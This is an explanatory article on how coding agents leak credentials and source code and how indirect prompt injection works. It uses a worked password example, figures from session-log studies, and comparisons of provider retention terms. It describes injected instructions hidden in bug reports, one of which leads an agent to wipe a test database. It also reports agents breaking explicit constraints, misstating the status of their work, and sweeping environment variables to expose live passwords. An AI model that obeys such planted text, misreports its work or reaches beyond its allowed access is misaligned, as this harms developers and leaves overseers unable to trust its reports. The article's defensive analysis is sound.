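# Secret leakage and prompt injection in coding agents

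## What a coding agent sends to the model

A coding agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can read files, edit code and execute commands for a developer. Widely used examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor. The model usually runs on a provider's servers, so the program has to send it all the project information it needs, including source code, error messages, settings and the output of recent commands.

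This arrangement creates two security problems. A secret is any value that gives access to anyone who knows it, such as a password, an API key, an access token or a private key. Secret leakage happens when the agent sends such a value along with everything else and it ends up in places its owner never intended. Prompt injection happens when text from a stranger reaches the model and the model treats it as an instruction.

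### One step of the loop

Engineers call the program around the model the harness. It assembles the text that goes to the model, carries out the actions the model asks for and enforces permissions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle as OpenAI built it for Codex:

1. The harness assembles a model request, which is the full text for this step: instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier tool use. Everything the model can see in a given request is its context.
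2. The model answers either with text for the user or with a tool call, a structured request that the harness perform an action. A tool argument is a value that the model writes into the call, such as the text of a shell command.
3. The harness runs the tool, if the permissions allow it.
4. The harness adds the tool call and its output, the tool result, to the conversation and returns to the first step.

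The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that an agent takes about 8 steps and 11 tool calls on average per user request. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected session logs from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them, and shell commands make up more than 45% of the tool calls in those logs. A shell command can print almost anything that the user's account can read, and its output becomes a tool result.

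### What a request contains, and why it repeats

According to Bolin, a Codex request has three main parts: general instructions for the model, a list of tools, and the input. The tool list includes any tools the user has connected through MCP (Model Context Protocol), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data through programs called MCP servers. The input starts with a description of the sandbox and its permissions, followed by the user's standing instructions, the current working directory and type of shell, and finally what the user typed. Many projects keep standing instructions in an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads for the agent.

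Some of this is private even before the user types a request. The working directory in Bolin's sample request includes his user name. *SlotGuard* (2026), a proposal for filtering what leaves the developer's machine, separates such identifying details (paths, branch names, hostnames, email addresses) from secret values, which grant access to something. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads project instructions, notes from earlier sessions, the names of MCP tools and descriptions of skills before the user types. A skill is an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that extends an agent. Claude Code also includes a snapshot of the current branch and recent commits. The user sees little of this on screen. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, an interactive simulation of a session, gives a representative size of 4,200 tokens (chunks of text a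 few characters long) for the system prompt alone and notes that the user never sees it.

The next request contains nearly all of it again, because the model retains nothing between requests. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) treats resending as the normal behaviour of chat and coding agents unless they shorten the conversation. OpenAI's interface also lets a program refer to the previous response by an identifier and leave the history with the provider. Bolin explains that Codex does not use this option, mainly so that each request is self-contained and the tool also works for customers who do not want the provider to store anything.

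Each request resends the text from earlier steps, so the total grows quickly. If every step adds the same amount of text, 40 requests carry 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 portions, of which only 40 are new. The repeated share is even larger in real sessions. *TokTier* (2026), which reanalysed the TraceLab data, found that the median Claude Code step carried 126,180 tokens that the provider had already processed and 857 new tokens.

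### A password in request 7

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a web application cannot reach its test database. Over the first six requests, the agent lists the project's files, starts the application and looks at the error. In its reply to request 6, the model calls a tool to read the database configuration file, which contains a host name, a port, a user name and the password "maple-otter-42". The harness reads the file locally, then sends its text, including the password, to the provider for the first time in request 7.

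The session has 40 requests. If the harness trims nothing, the password appears in 34 of them, from request 7 to request 40. The sessions counted in *TokTier* average about 84 steps, so a session of this length is not unusual.

Suppose the model then tests the connection to check whether the port number is wrong. In its reply to request 9, it writes a command that includes the password as a tool argument. This is sensible if the aim is to fix the connection, and *Soei* (2026) found agents passing secrets into commands in one developer's real logs. The password has now been sent both to and from the model. From request 10 onwards, each request contains it twice, once in the file's text and once in the command, so the harness has sent it 65 times by the end of the session.

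Most of the damage from the 65 transmissions, if there is any, comes with request 7, when the password first leaves the machine. The later transmissions prolong the exposure. If the developer notices at request 15 and deletes the password from the file, later requests still contain it, because editing the file does not change the copy already in the conversation. If the developer switches to another provider's model halfway through and the harness carries the history over, the new provider receives the password too. A developer who resumes the session the following week sends the whole conversation again. Changing the password at the database makes all the copies useless.

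### Where the copies are afterwards

The provider has received the password, and the contract determines how long the provider keeps it. The remaining copies are on the developer's own systems and are easier to forget.

Claude Code saves a transcript of each session in plain text on the developer's disk. Anthropic says that if a tool reads a credentials file or a command prints a credential, the value goes into the transcript, where only the operating system's file permissions protect it. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, but it keeps those from Anthropic's desktop app indefinitely unless the user sets a limit.

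The command may also be saved in the shell's history, the list of past commands that a terminal keeps. This varies by product and version. Microsoft's release notes *December 2025 (version 1.108)* describe a setting added to its editor Visual Studio Code that keeps the agent's commands out of the history, while a Cursor user complained in the forum thread *Cursor CLI fills zsh history file with shell env config snippets* that the agent's commands were appearing in the user's own history. When a developer tells Claude Code to run a command and not to ask again, the harness saves the approval as a rule in a local settings file, and if that rule includes the text of the command, the password is saved too.

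Modern harnesses also log prompts, replies, tool arguments and tool results in full, according to *Agentic process evidence* (2026). The paper argues for keeping these records as complete as possible because they help people reconstruct what an agent did. Agents that run in the cloud leave the same kind of record on someone else's server. The session logs in *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset from GitHub's cloud agent platform, contain every tool call with its arguments and result. But a complete log also contains any password that appeared in the session.

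The last party to receive the secret is the service that the command contacts. The database is meant to receive it, but a model can write the wrong address, and a service can log the failed attempt. OpenAI notes that when the agent passes the secret to an outside MCP server, the data falls under that server's own retention policy.

### Summaries, caches and retention periods

Three things complicate the count of 34, and none of them reliably brings the password back.

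Long conversations eventually fill the context window, the maximum that a model can process at once. The harness then replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. Suppose this happens after request 20, when 14 requests have carried the password. To produce the summary, Claude Code sends a separate request that repeats the history, which brings the count to 15. If the summary omits the password, the count may stay at 15. If the summary keeps it, the remaining 20 requests carry it too, and the total is 35, one more than without compaction.

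Claude Code can also bring the password back into the context right after compaction, when it re-reads up to five of the files it has read or edited. It chooses the most recently modified files and leaves out the content of any over 5,000 tokens. If the agent has just corrected the port number in a short configuration file, that file is a strong candidate. When Codex compacts a conversation, OpenAI's server returns a shorter list of items, including an encrypted block that, in Bolin's words, "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". A developer cannot read the block to check whether the password survived.

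Delegation has a similar effect. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the main agent handed at least one task to a subagent, a helper with its own context. If a subagent had read the configuration file, the main conversation might never have contained the password, but the subagent's requests would still have included it.

Even with caching, the harness sends the full text. The provider recognises the opening part from a recent request and reuses the numerical results it computed then, which saves time and money. It keeps these results only briefly. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes them as held in memory only, with a minimum lifetime of five minutes or an hour. OpenAI may store them in encrypted form on the machines that run the model, for at most 24 hours.

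How long the provider keeps the data matters more. Under Anthropic's *Data policies* as of May 2026, the company kept Claude Code data for 30 days for business customers and for consumers who had declined to let it train on their data. It kept data for five years for consumers who had agreed, and it kept transcripts sent with bug reports for five years too. A bug report includes the full conversation, so a developer who reported trouble with the database session would also have sent the password. OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days by default, and its main interface for agents stores responses for at least 30 days unless the customer turns that off. If a provider keeps each request for 30 days, the last copy of the password expires 30 days after request 40, not after request 7.

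Large customers can ask the provider to retain less data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) commits the company to keeping neither prompts nor responses from eligible ones once it has processed a request. This reduces exposure at the provider, but it doesn't affect the transcript on the laptop, the shell history or the MCP server.

### Ways in, and one way to keep a secret out

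The configuration file is only one of several routes by which the password could have reached the model.

| Way in | What it would look like here | First request to carry the password |
|---|---|---|
| The user pastes it | The developer types the password into the chat to save time | The one that carries the message |
| The agent reads a file | The model asks for the configuration file | The one after the read |
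| A program prints it | The application writes its settings to the terminal on starting | The one after the run |
| A tool returns it | An MCP server for the team's wiki delivers a page of login details | The one after the call |
| An instruction file contains it | CLAUDE.md includes a line on how to log in to the test database | Request 1 |

The developer makes a choice only in the first row, and perhaps in the last. Program output is the hardest to foresee, since nobody reads every line that a start-up script prints. Skills that come with scripts can also leak secrets through their output. The harness's own configuration files often hold keys for MCP servers. The harness can use these keys without showing them to the model, but they enter the context if the agent opens the file.

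Codex itself needs a credential for every request, so that the provider knows whom to bill. Codex sends it in a header of the web request, and OpenAI's server builds the model's prompt only from the body, so the model never sees the credential. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping credentials out of the prompt for everything an agent connects to. The model names a connector, such as "test database", and a trusted component outside the model's view adds the credential to the outgoing request. Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code follows this principle for GitHub logins, using a proxy so that the login never enters the machine where the agent works.

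With such a connector, the count in the example would be zero, provided the password appeared nowhere else in the project. Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic AI and test the company's own credential vault in the paper they wrote describing it, but their reasoning does not depend on the product, because a value that never enters the context cannot spread from it.

### Instructions from strangers

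The tool result that contained the password could as easily have contained text written by someone else. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to software developers' habit of joining their own instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt, then relying on the answer as if a firm boundary separated the two.

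In direct prompt injection, the user types text that overrides the system's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, someone without access to the system plants instructions in material the agent will read, so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of its user. Coding agents are mainly exposed to the indirect kind because they read bug reports, web pages, third-party package documentation, tool descriptions from MCP servers, and skills from public collections, most of which anyone can write.

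David C's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the user's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never interprets that text as a command. A language model has no such separate channel, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

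Harnesses do label their material. Codex gives each message a role, and Bolin lists the roles in descending order of the weight they should have: system, developer, user, assistant. David C grants that marking off untrusted content makes an attack harder, but argues that the labels impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, so the model may respect them most of the time but nothing guarantees that it will. To measure how often it fails, researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the agent followed the injected instructions.

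David C suggests thinking of the problem as a confused deputy, an established computer security term for a program that has authority and takes direction from someone who lacks it. A coding agent runs with the developer's file access and logins. A stranger who writes a bug report has neither, but doesn't need them if the agent will act on the report's text. Software engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" and that the sensible course is to limit what a confused one could do. The article quotes a rule of thumb from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This rule is severe for a coding agent, because a large part of its job is reading strangers' text while holding the developer's privileges.

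### From exposure to harm

Kenney and colleagues arrange the ways in which credentials come to grief in agent systems as a chain of five stages. The invented password can pass through all of them:

1. **Introduction.** A message, source file, tool definition or server configuration contains a reusable secret. Here it is the database configuration file.
2. **Propagation.** The context, the conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages duplicate it. The 34 requests belong here, as do the transcript and the shell history.
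3. **Trigger.** Something leads to disclosure or misuse: an injected instruction, a malicious tool response, or, in the authors' phrase, "ordinary model error". The model might save its connection test as a script and publish it with the rest of the code.
4. **Execution.** The credential authorises whatever its privileges allow, such as reading, writing or deleting data, or moving on into other systems. A password with full rights to the database does more harm at this point than one that can only read a single table.
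5. **Persistence.** The credential goes on working outside the session that leaked it. A live secret is a leaked one that still worked when somebody checked it.

The chain sorts cases but doesn't estimate how often they move from one stage to the next. It shows how far a secret can travel without an attacker. The password had left the machine by request 7 and was in a command by request 10, because a developer asked for help and a model competently provided it. Even the trigger can be an honest mistake. An attacker is necessary only at the fourth stage, and may just need a copy of the secret that somebody left in public.

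Injection can also do harm when the first two stages are empty. Kenney and colleagues state that their remedy does not prevent this, because an agent that holds no secret can still carry out an authorised but destructive operation. The agent in the example might have a connector instead of a password and read a bug report in which a stranger has hidden an instruction to clear the test database. If the model complies, the trusted component adds the credential as designed, the database accepts the command, and the data is lost even though the password stays secret.

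## Secrets in the logs of real coding sessions

The previous section used an invented password, but real ones turn up in session logs. *Soei*, an October 2026 preprint by Mohammed Nayeem Khan and Sarun Kumar K S of Intel, counts the secrets in logs from Khan's own workstation and separates those a person typed from those an agent wrote. The paper is mainly about a system for checking what coding agents have actually done, and the count was part of a test of its prototype.

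### One developer's logs

The logs cover all 45 sessions run on that machine in GitHub Copilot's agent mode in Visual Studio Code between 23 April and 5 October 2026. They contain 102,233 records, each of which is one logged event, such as a prompt, a message from the agent or the start of a tool call. The agent ran tools 20,577 times. The sessions were all real work, including web portals, data pipelines, documentation and tests of newly manufactured chips.

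Khan and Kumar searched the records for text that looked like a credential: access tokens for GitHub, Slack and Amazon's cloud service AWS, the header line of a private key, and lines that assign a value to a password. Their program counted the matches but did not store or print the values. It found matches in 1,326 records (about 1.3% of the total) across 16 of the 45 sessions.

Only 44 of these records are prompts from the developer. Another 654 are messages from the agent and 628 are tool arguments, so the agent wrote almost 97% of the records that matched. This suggests that agents repeat a secret far more often than people type it, both in what they tell the user and in the commands they run. Developers who are careful about what they type therefore control only a small part of the copying. Khan and Kumar add that any tool that displays tool call details can show these secrets on screen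 or in a screen recording.

Part of the imbalance comes from volume, since the developer sent roughly 2,336 prompts and the agent made almost nine tool calls for each. Calls also appear somewhat more likely than prompts to contain a match. If every call has one record of its arguments, a rough estimate is 3% of calls, compared with about 1.9% of prompts.

The figures for messages and tool arguments are also so close that the same secrets may have been counted twice. Some logs record a tool call both in the message that requests it and when the tool starts, and the paper does not discuss whether these logs do. If they do, the agent wrote secrets about half as often as recorded, which would still be about 15 times as often as the developer typed one.

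A bigger gap is that all 1,326 matching records in Khan's logs are prompts, messages or tool arguments, and none are tool results. Tool results can contain secrets, as in the earlier example, where the model first received the password in the text of a configuration file. It is unlikely that none of the 20,577 tool executions printed a credential. More likely, the logs omit tool output, since the paper describes the prototype as reading only identifiers and success flags for completed calls. If so, the study shows what the agent did with secrets once it had them, but not where it got most of them, and the model's context contained more than 1,326 copies.

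### Copies and secrets

Many records can contain the same secret. Khan and Kumar class 208 of the matches as high-confidence tokens, but these came from 5 distinct tokens in 11 sessions, so each token appeared about 42 times on average.

| What one can count | The invented password, in its 40-request session | High-confidence tokens in *Soei* | What the number is useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct secrets | 1 | 5 | Knowing how many credentials to replace |
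| Copies in the log | 2 (the file's text and the command) | 208 | Knowing how much there is to clean up |
| Transmissions to the model | 65 | Unknown | Judging what the provider received |

The study counted 208 occurrences of leaked tokens but only 5 distinct credentials, so reading 208 as the number of compromised credentials would overstate it by a factor of 42. The count of 5, however, doesn't show how widely the tokens had spread. Neither count measures how often the tokens were sent to the model, because the log keeps each message once, even when many requests repeat it.

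Each of the 11 sessions contained at least one of the five tokens, so at least one token must have appeared in three or more sessions. A new session doesn't inherit the old conversation, so the developer may have pasted the token again, or the agent may have read it from a file. Files do carry material between these sessions. The study found 292 cases in which the agent read a file that it had last changed in a different session, with a median gap of 8.8 days. Khan and Kumar did not trace the tokens themselves, so we don't know whether any returned this way.

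Long sessions could explain much of the repetition. The longest lasted about 43 days, and six of the 45 transcripts hold 48.1% of all the data. If the agent needed the same token for every deployment in one of those six sessions, that token alone could account for a large share of the 208 matches. The paper doesn't report matches per session, so readers can't tell from it whether the copies cluster this way.

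Press reports also mix up these units. The security firm Apiiro published findings on secrets in Claude Code's saved command approvals. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gave 1,122 as the number of secrets in the files, while The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) gave it as the number of public copies of the file.

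### How far the count can be trusted

At least 1,118 of the 1,326 records contain weaker evidence of a secret than a high-confidence token. A pattern that looks for lines assigning a value to a password matches real passwords, but it also matches placeholders, dummy values for tests and examples from manuals.

Khan and Kumar report no audit of the secret patterns, so the share of false matches is unknown. Their audit of another set of rules, which tested whether the agent had checked its work after the last edit, shows how often plausible rules can be wrong. Khan inspected random samples of 30 cases without seeing the expected answer. The first version of the rules had correctly identified unchecked work in 20 of 30 cases, and after three revisions the rules were correct in 25 of 30.

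The patterns must also miss some secrets. They cover the token formats of only three companies, and a database password inside a connection address may not look like an assignment. "maple-otter-42" would match in a configuration file that labels it as a password, but perhaps not in the command the agent wrote to test the connection. The total could therefore be too high or too low.

The five tokens are the most certain part of the result, but the paper does not report whether any of them still worked. Khan and Kumar say only that the affected credentials need replacing before anyone else uses the logs. The number of working secrets is therefore unknown and could be zero.

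These results don't show how often other people's coding sessions contain secrets. The 45 sessions, 16 of which (36%) contained a secret, all come from one developer who used one product at a chip company. They are also not independent, since the same tokens recur in several of them. A colleague who keeps credentials in a vault might have none in his logs, and someone who manages servers all day might have them in every session. Khan and Kumar call the work an "existence and magnitude pilot".

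The researchers also stand to benefit from a high count, because their proposed system removes secrets before storing anything. Outsiders cannot check the count because the researchers are keeping the logs private, partly because of the secrets in them. But according to the paper, the scripts run unchanged on any folder of the same kind of Copilot transcripts, so other developers could repeat the search on their own machines. A few dozen such results would be more useful than a more precise analysis of Khan's logs.

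### What larger collections add

Much larger sets of logs exist, but they mostly measure how often secrets could leak rather than how often they do.

The September 2026 version of SWE-chat, the collection by Baumann and colleagues, has almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and nearly 2 million tool calls. More than 45% of the calls are shell commands. These include about 245,000 basic file commands, such as listing a folder or printing a file, and about 31,600 network commands, which log in to other machines, copy files to them or fetch data from web services. Agents also used their dedicated file-reading tools about 294,000 times. Any of these calls could expose a credential, and the network commands are an obvious place to find one as a tool argument. But most file reads return nothing secret, so we can't calculate the number of leaks from these counts.

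According to their ethics statement, Baumann and colleagues used Microsoft's Presidio to remove names, email addresses and phone numbers, and then used TruffleHog, a program that scans text for credentials, to remove API keys, access tokens and database addresses. They do not report how many credentials TruffleHog found, how many were distinct, or how many sessions contained them. Those counts would have covered hundreds of developers, whereas *Soei* covers one.

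The paper also does not specify whether TruffleHog scanned the dataset's tool calls and the values they returned. Its description of the clean-up mentions only "every user prompt and every assistant response". The omission matters because 47% of the matching records in Khan's logs were tool arguments.

Even a perfect clean-up would protect only the researchers' copy of the logs. Developers in SWE-chat had installed a tool that logs their sessions and pushed the logs to public branches on GitHub, where the researchers found them. Any credential in those logs was therefore public before the dataset existed. Apiiro's findings confirm that this happens. InfoQ reports a combined total of 1,160 secrets in repository histories, shared settings files and agent transcripts stored in repositories. There is no separate figure for the transcripts.

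People who publish their sessions are also an unusual group. They know that others may read the logs, so they may be more careful with credentials. About 16% of the sessions come from the repository of Entire, the company that makes the logging tool. A rate from SWE-chat would be a poor estimate for private company code, where agents may work alongside production databases and internal services.

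*AgentLogs* avoids some of this selection. GitHub shows the logs of its cloud agents to anyone who visits a public repository, so the researchers could collect 635,886 sessions from 40,565 repositories without asking developers to install anything. The logs include more than 28 million tool calls and, unlike Khan's, keep the results as well as the arguments. The researchers left names, email addresses and profile texts out of the user records to limit personal data. The paper does not mention searching the logs for secrets or removing them, so it gives no count of secrets.

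If someone published a count, comparing it with other studies would need care. In *AgentLogs*, a session is one run of the agent on a request, while other studies use the word for a whole conversation. *AgentLogs* has 363,624 of what it calls tasks, which are the nearest equivalent to sessions in SWE-chat. Splitting a conversation into several runs changes the share of sessions that contain a secret, even if the agent behaves identically. Each run also takes place in a fresh sandbox on GitHub's servers, so the agent cannot find credentials stored on a developer's laptop, though it can still read whatever the repository contains or the environment provides.

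*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 20,574 sessions. Of these, 5,785 come from an earlier version of SWE-chat, and the researchers gathered the other 14,789 from public repositories where developers had used a tool called SpecStory to save their chats. Adding this total to SWE-chat's would therefore count some sessions twice.

Tang and colleagues used a language model to find episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, not to find leaks. A second pass discarded episodes that the conversation did not support, which left 16,118. If an agent prints a password and the developer doesn't notice, or notices and changes the password without comment, the method records no episode. The researchers also kept only the beginning and end of the agent's long turns, which could remove a credential from the middle of a long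 output, and they redacted sensitive personal information from the episodes they extracted. Finding no leaks among the episodes would therefore not be evidence that the sessions had none.

### What redaction hides

TraceLab, the source of the previous section's figures on steps and tool calls, shows the trade-off most clearly. According to *AgentLogs*, the TraceLab team released 4,265 conversations from 43 developers after removing the prompts, the tool inputs and the agents' output. This protects the developers well, because nobody can recover a password from text that was left out of the release. Readers can still study how long sessions last, how many tokens they use and how often agents call tools.

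It also removes everything in which Khan and Kumar found secrets, so the absence of secrets in a dataset cleaned this way is a result of the cleaning. If Khan had released his logs in the same form, all 1,326 matching records would have lost the text that matched, and a reader could not have distinguished his logs from those of someone who had never exposed a credential.

The largest set of logs has the same limitation for outsiders. *AgentLogs* mentions a study in which Microsoft researchers analysed 13.5 million Copilot conversations and published only aggregate figures. This is usually a sensible way to handle private conversations, and it still allows a count of secrets, since a count is an aggregate. A team can search the raw text, count the distinct matches, publish the totals and then delete the text. *Soei* did this on a small scale without printing any credentials. Teams with large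 collections could also report how many sessions and users were affected, separate prompts from tool arguments and tool results, and have someone check a sample of the matches under suitable controls. Readers could then tell whether Khan's logs are typical.

### The missing configuration file

Udinmwen's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, published on the technology site TechRadar in November 2026, describes such a case. An AI coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all of the computer's environment variables instead and exposed live passwords.

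Environment variables are named values that the operating system passes to running programs. Developers often put credentials there to keep them out of source files, which might end up in a public repository. A program normally looks up only the value it needs, but an agent trying to work out what is missing may request the whole list, including every credential.

In this case the credentials would first appear in a tool result, and Khan and Kumar report no matches in tool results. A search like theirs would detect the leak only if the agent later repeated one of the values in a message or command.

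The case appears to come from NordLayer, a network security company. TechRadar tagged the story with the company's name and its product AI Scout, which Udinmwen's *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (2026) had presented a month earlier as a way to see a business's AI tools, prompts and agents in one place. A company that monitors its customers' agents can observe sessions that academic researchers never see, but it also gains customers when such stories circulate. The missing file, the sweep through the environment variables and the statement that the passwords were live are therefore best treated as a vendor's report. The sequence of events is plausible, but one selected case doesn't show how common it is.

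The word "leak" is also ambiguous here, and its two possible meanings have very different consequences. It could mean that the passwords went to the model's provider, which happens whenever a cloud-based model receives such a list, or that they reached someone who could misuse them.

TechRadar also gave the story a headline about an assistant that had read whole configuration files in ten sessions and admitted exposing production passwords and tokens for an HR system. This may be another incident, since repeatedly reading the same files is a different failure from not finding one. The admission is weak evidence of what the assistant read, and the commands and their output are better evidence. When a user asks a model what went wrong, it composes an answer from the text in its context and can be mistaken. Tang and colleagues classified 22.58% of their episodes as inaccurate self-reporting,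 in which the agent misstated the status of its own work.

According to TechRadar's summary, agents also lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings. A warning that the developer gave last week is missing from a new session unless the harness saved it or the developer wrote it into an instruction file. Even when the warning is in the model's context, the agent may not follow it. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, breaking an explicit constraint was the most common problem, at 38.33% of episodes. They counted only cases in which a developer objected, so the figure doesn't show how often agents obey. It does suggest that telling the agent in CLAUDE.md never to print credentials protects them less than keeping them where the agent cannot read them.

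## Source code sent to model providers

Unlike a leaked password, which a company can replace in minutes, source code can't be replaced once somebody has copied it. An agent with a cloud-based model has to send code to the provider in order to work on it, so a company that uses one can't withhold all its code. It can only decide how much to send, to whom and under which contract.

### How code leaves the project

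In a coding agent, the model chooses most of the code that is sent to the provider, whereas a developer who pastes a function into a chatbot chooses the lines to send. The agent sends the files it opens and the lines that match its searches of the project. When it reviews a change, it sends the old version, the new version and usually some of the code around them. Later requests send all of this again.

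Some products send more than the developer's question and the files it concerns. In a 2026 announcement about its Copilot assistant, GitHub said it may collect data including the code around the cursor, file names, the repository's structure and how the user navigates it. When a developer runs Claude Code on the web, Anthropic copies the repository to a virtual machine it manages, although the model receives only the parts that the agent reads.

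Indexing can send most of a project before anyone has asked about it. An index lets an agent find code by meaning as well as by exact wording. Cursor described its own index in its 2025 documentation, and Willison (2025) quotes a fuller account from the company. It works like this:

1. The editor splits the project into small chunks and uploads them to Cursor's server.
2. The server computes an embedding for each chunk, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It stores the embedding with a disguised file path and discards the text.
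3. When the developer asks a question, the server computes an embedding for the question and looks for the closest stored ones.
4. The server returns the disguised paths and line numbers, and the editor reads those lines from the developer's disk.
5. The editor sends the lines back to the server as material for the answer.

An indexed file therefore leaves the machine once even if nobody asks about it, and a relevant passage leaves at least twice. Cursor also assembles the final prompt on its own servers, even for customers who use their own API key with a model provider, so both Cursor and the provider receive the code.

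People disagree about whether stored embeddings amount to a copy of the code. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Has anybody had to try to cleanup after having privacy mode disabled?* claims that embeddings can't be turned back into source code and that Cursor deletes them after six weeks of inactivity. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, a paper Willison was reminded of, reconstructed short passages from embeddings alone. It didn't test Cursor's index, so it gives reason to doubt the first claim but doesn't disprove it.

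Cursor's policy used to state that plaintext code ceased to exist after each indexing request. Cursor removed that wording on 29 August 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The edit doesn't show that Cursor has started keeping code.

### What providers may do with it

In the table, the Claude Code terms come from Anthropic's *Data usage* as it stood in May 2026, and the Copilot terms come from GitHub's announcement. The Cursor terms come from a June 2026 version of Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* and from the September text that ConductAtlas quotes.

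| | Claude Code | GitHub Copilot | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on code from personal plans | Yes, if the user's training setting is on | Yes, from 24 April 2026, unless the user opts out | Yes, if Privacy Mode is off |
| Training on code from business plans | No, unless the customer chooses to provide data | No | Depends on Privacy Mode |
| How long the provider keeps it | 30 days, or five years for personal users who allow training | The announcement gives no period | With Privacy Mode on, outside model providers store nothing; with it off, Cursor may store code |
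| Main exception | Transcripts that users send as feedback | Code from repositories that enterprises own, which GitHub excludes from training | Conversations that set off a provider's abuse detector |

Anthropic may train on a Claude Code session if the developer signs in with a personal Pro account and leaves training on, but normally not if the same developer signs in with an employer's Team account. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* introduced the training choice and names Claude Code, so a developer can't assume that a programming tool falls under business terms.

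GitHub states in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that it doesn't train on private repository content "at rest", meaning the copy in storage. This promise doesn't cover code that Copilot processes while a developer is working. For example, if a developer on a personal Pro plan asks Copilot to explain the billing module in a private repository, Copilot has to process some of that code to answer, and GitHub may train on what it processed unless the developer has opted out.

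Feedback can also change the retention period. Claude Code sometimes asks whether Anthropic may look at a session. If the user agrees, the program removes text that matches known patterns of API keys and access tokens, then uploads the source code otherwise unchanged, and Anthropic keeps it for up to six months. Business customers who want no retention need an Enterprise plan, and Anthropic's account team must enable the option separately for each organisation.

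### Permitted, forbidden and disclosed

Reports about code "leaking" to AI tools can describe three quite different events. Take a 40-line function that calculates a company's prices:

- **Authorised processing.** A developer sends it through the assistant the company pays for, under terms the company has accepted.
- **Processing against the employer's rules.** The developer sends it through a personal account that the company has forbidden. The provider may be the same one, but it now holds the function under consumer terms.
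- **Disclosure to an outsider.** A competitor, a thief or another customer obtains the function, for instance because someone breaks into the provider or a model trained on the code reproduces it.

The difference between the first two can be purely administrative, even when the prompt is the same. WSU's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*, which applies to code that Washington State University owns or sponsors, approves Copilot only under licences the university manages, but staff may use a personal plan if they have turned training off and obtained written approval in advance.

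Personal accounts are common at work. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from the browser security company LayerX, found that 47% of workplace AI conversations ran through personal identities. Among conversations under a corporate email address, 14.4% used a personal subscription. Anthropic and GitHub both let personal users opt out of training, so Akamai's claim that providers used the data from these subscriptions for training is too broad.

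### What company monitoring has counted

Most published figures come from three security companies. Netskope inspects its customers' network traffic and published results in its annual Cloud and Threat Report in January 2026. It published a report on AI in July, and *Netskope says downstream AI data breaches are surging* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives that report's breakdown by type of data. Harmonic Security's *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (2026) covers what employees typed or uploaded in their browsers. Cyberhaven tracks data as employees move it into AI tools and reports its findings in the *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026).

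| Source and period | Population | What counts as source code | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netskope, October 2024 to October 2025 | Its customers | Code sent to an AI service against the customer's policy | Policy violations | 42% of violations; the average organisation had 223 violations a month |
| Netskope, June 2025 to July 2026 | A subset of its customers | The same | Policy violations | 35% of violations; the average organisation had 69 a week |
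| Harmonic Security, 2025 | Customers in the US and UK | Code that its software flags as sensitive | Detected instances in 22,458,240 prompts and uploads | 175,406 instances, or 30.3% of all sensitive ones |
| Cyberhaven, 2025 | 222 companies | Anything in the category "code", sensitive or not | Data put into AI tools | 8.3% |

None of the four results measures disclosures to outsiders, and only Netskope's figures measure policy violations. Netskope defines a violation as an attempt to send data against the organisation's policy, so its total can include attempts that its software blocked before the code reached the provider. Harmonic Security counts sensitive material whether or not the employer approved the tool. In its 2025 data, 16.9% of instances went through free personal accounts, and many of the others may have been authorised.

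The companies also mean different things by "sensitive". Cyberhaven found sensitive data in 39.7% of interactions with AI tools, while Harmonic Security's 579,113 instances come to about 2.6% of prompts and uploads. Differences in employees' carelessness are unlikely to explain a 15-fold gap. Cyberhaven relies on labels that its customers set, so its figure rises when customers apply those labels more broadly.

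BetaNews' 2025 article *AI tools present critical data risks in the enterprise* reported Cyberhaven's earlier finding that source code made up 18.7% of the sensitive data employees put into AI. The 8.3% in Cyberhaven's 2026 report is a share of all data, so the two figures don't show a fall. In the earlier results, 34.8% of the data was sensitive, which means sensitive source code was about 6.5% of all data (0.187 × 0.348). Code may well have become more common, but the two categories differ too much to be sure.

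Harmonic Security reported that technical data made up 25% of sensitive disclosures in the third quarter of 2025. Proprietary source code was 65% of that technical data, or about 16% of all sensitive disclosures. The company's figure for the whole year is nearly twice as high, probably in part because it combines "code" with "proprietary source code", and Harmonic Security acknowledges that a short snippet may be routine.

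### A share of violations and a share of prompts

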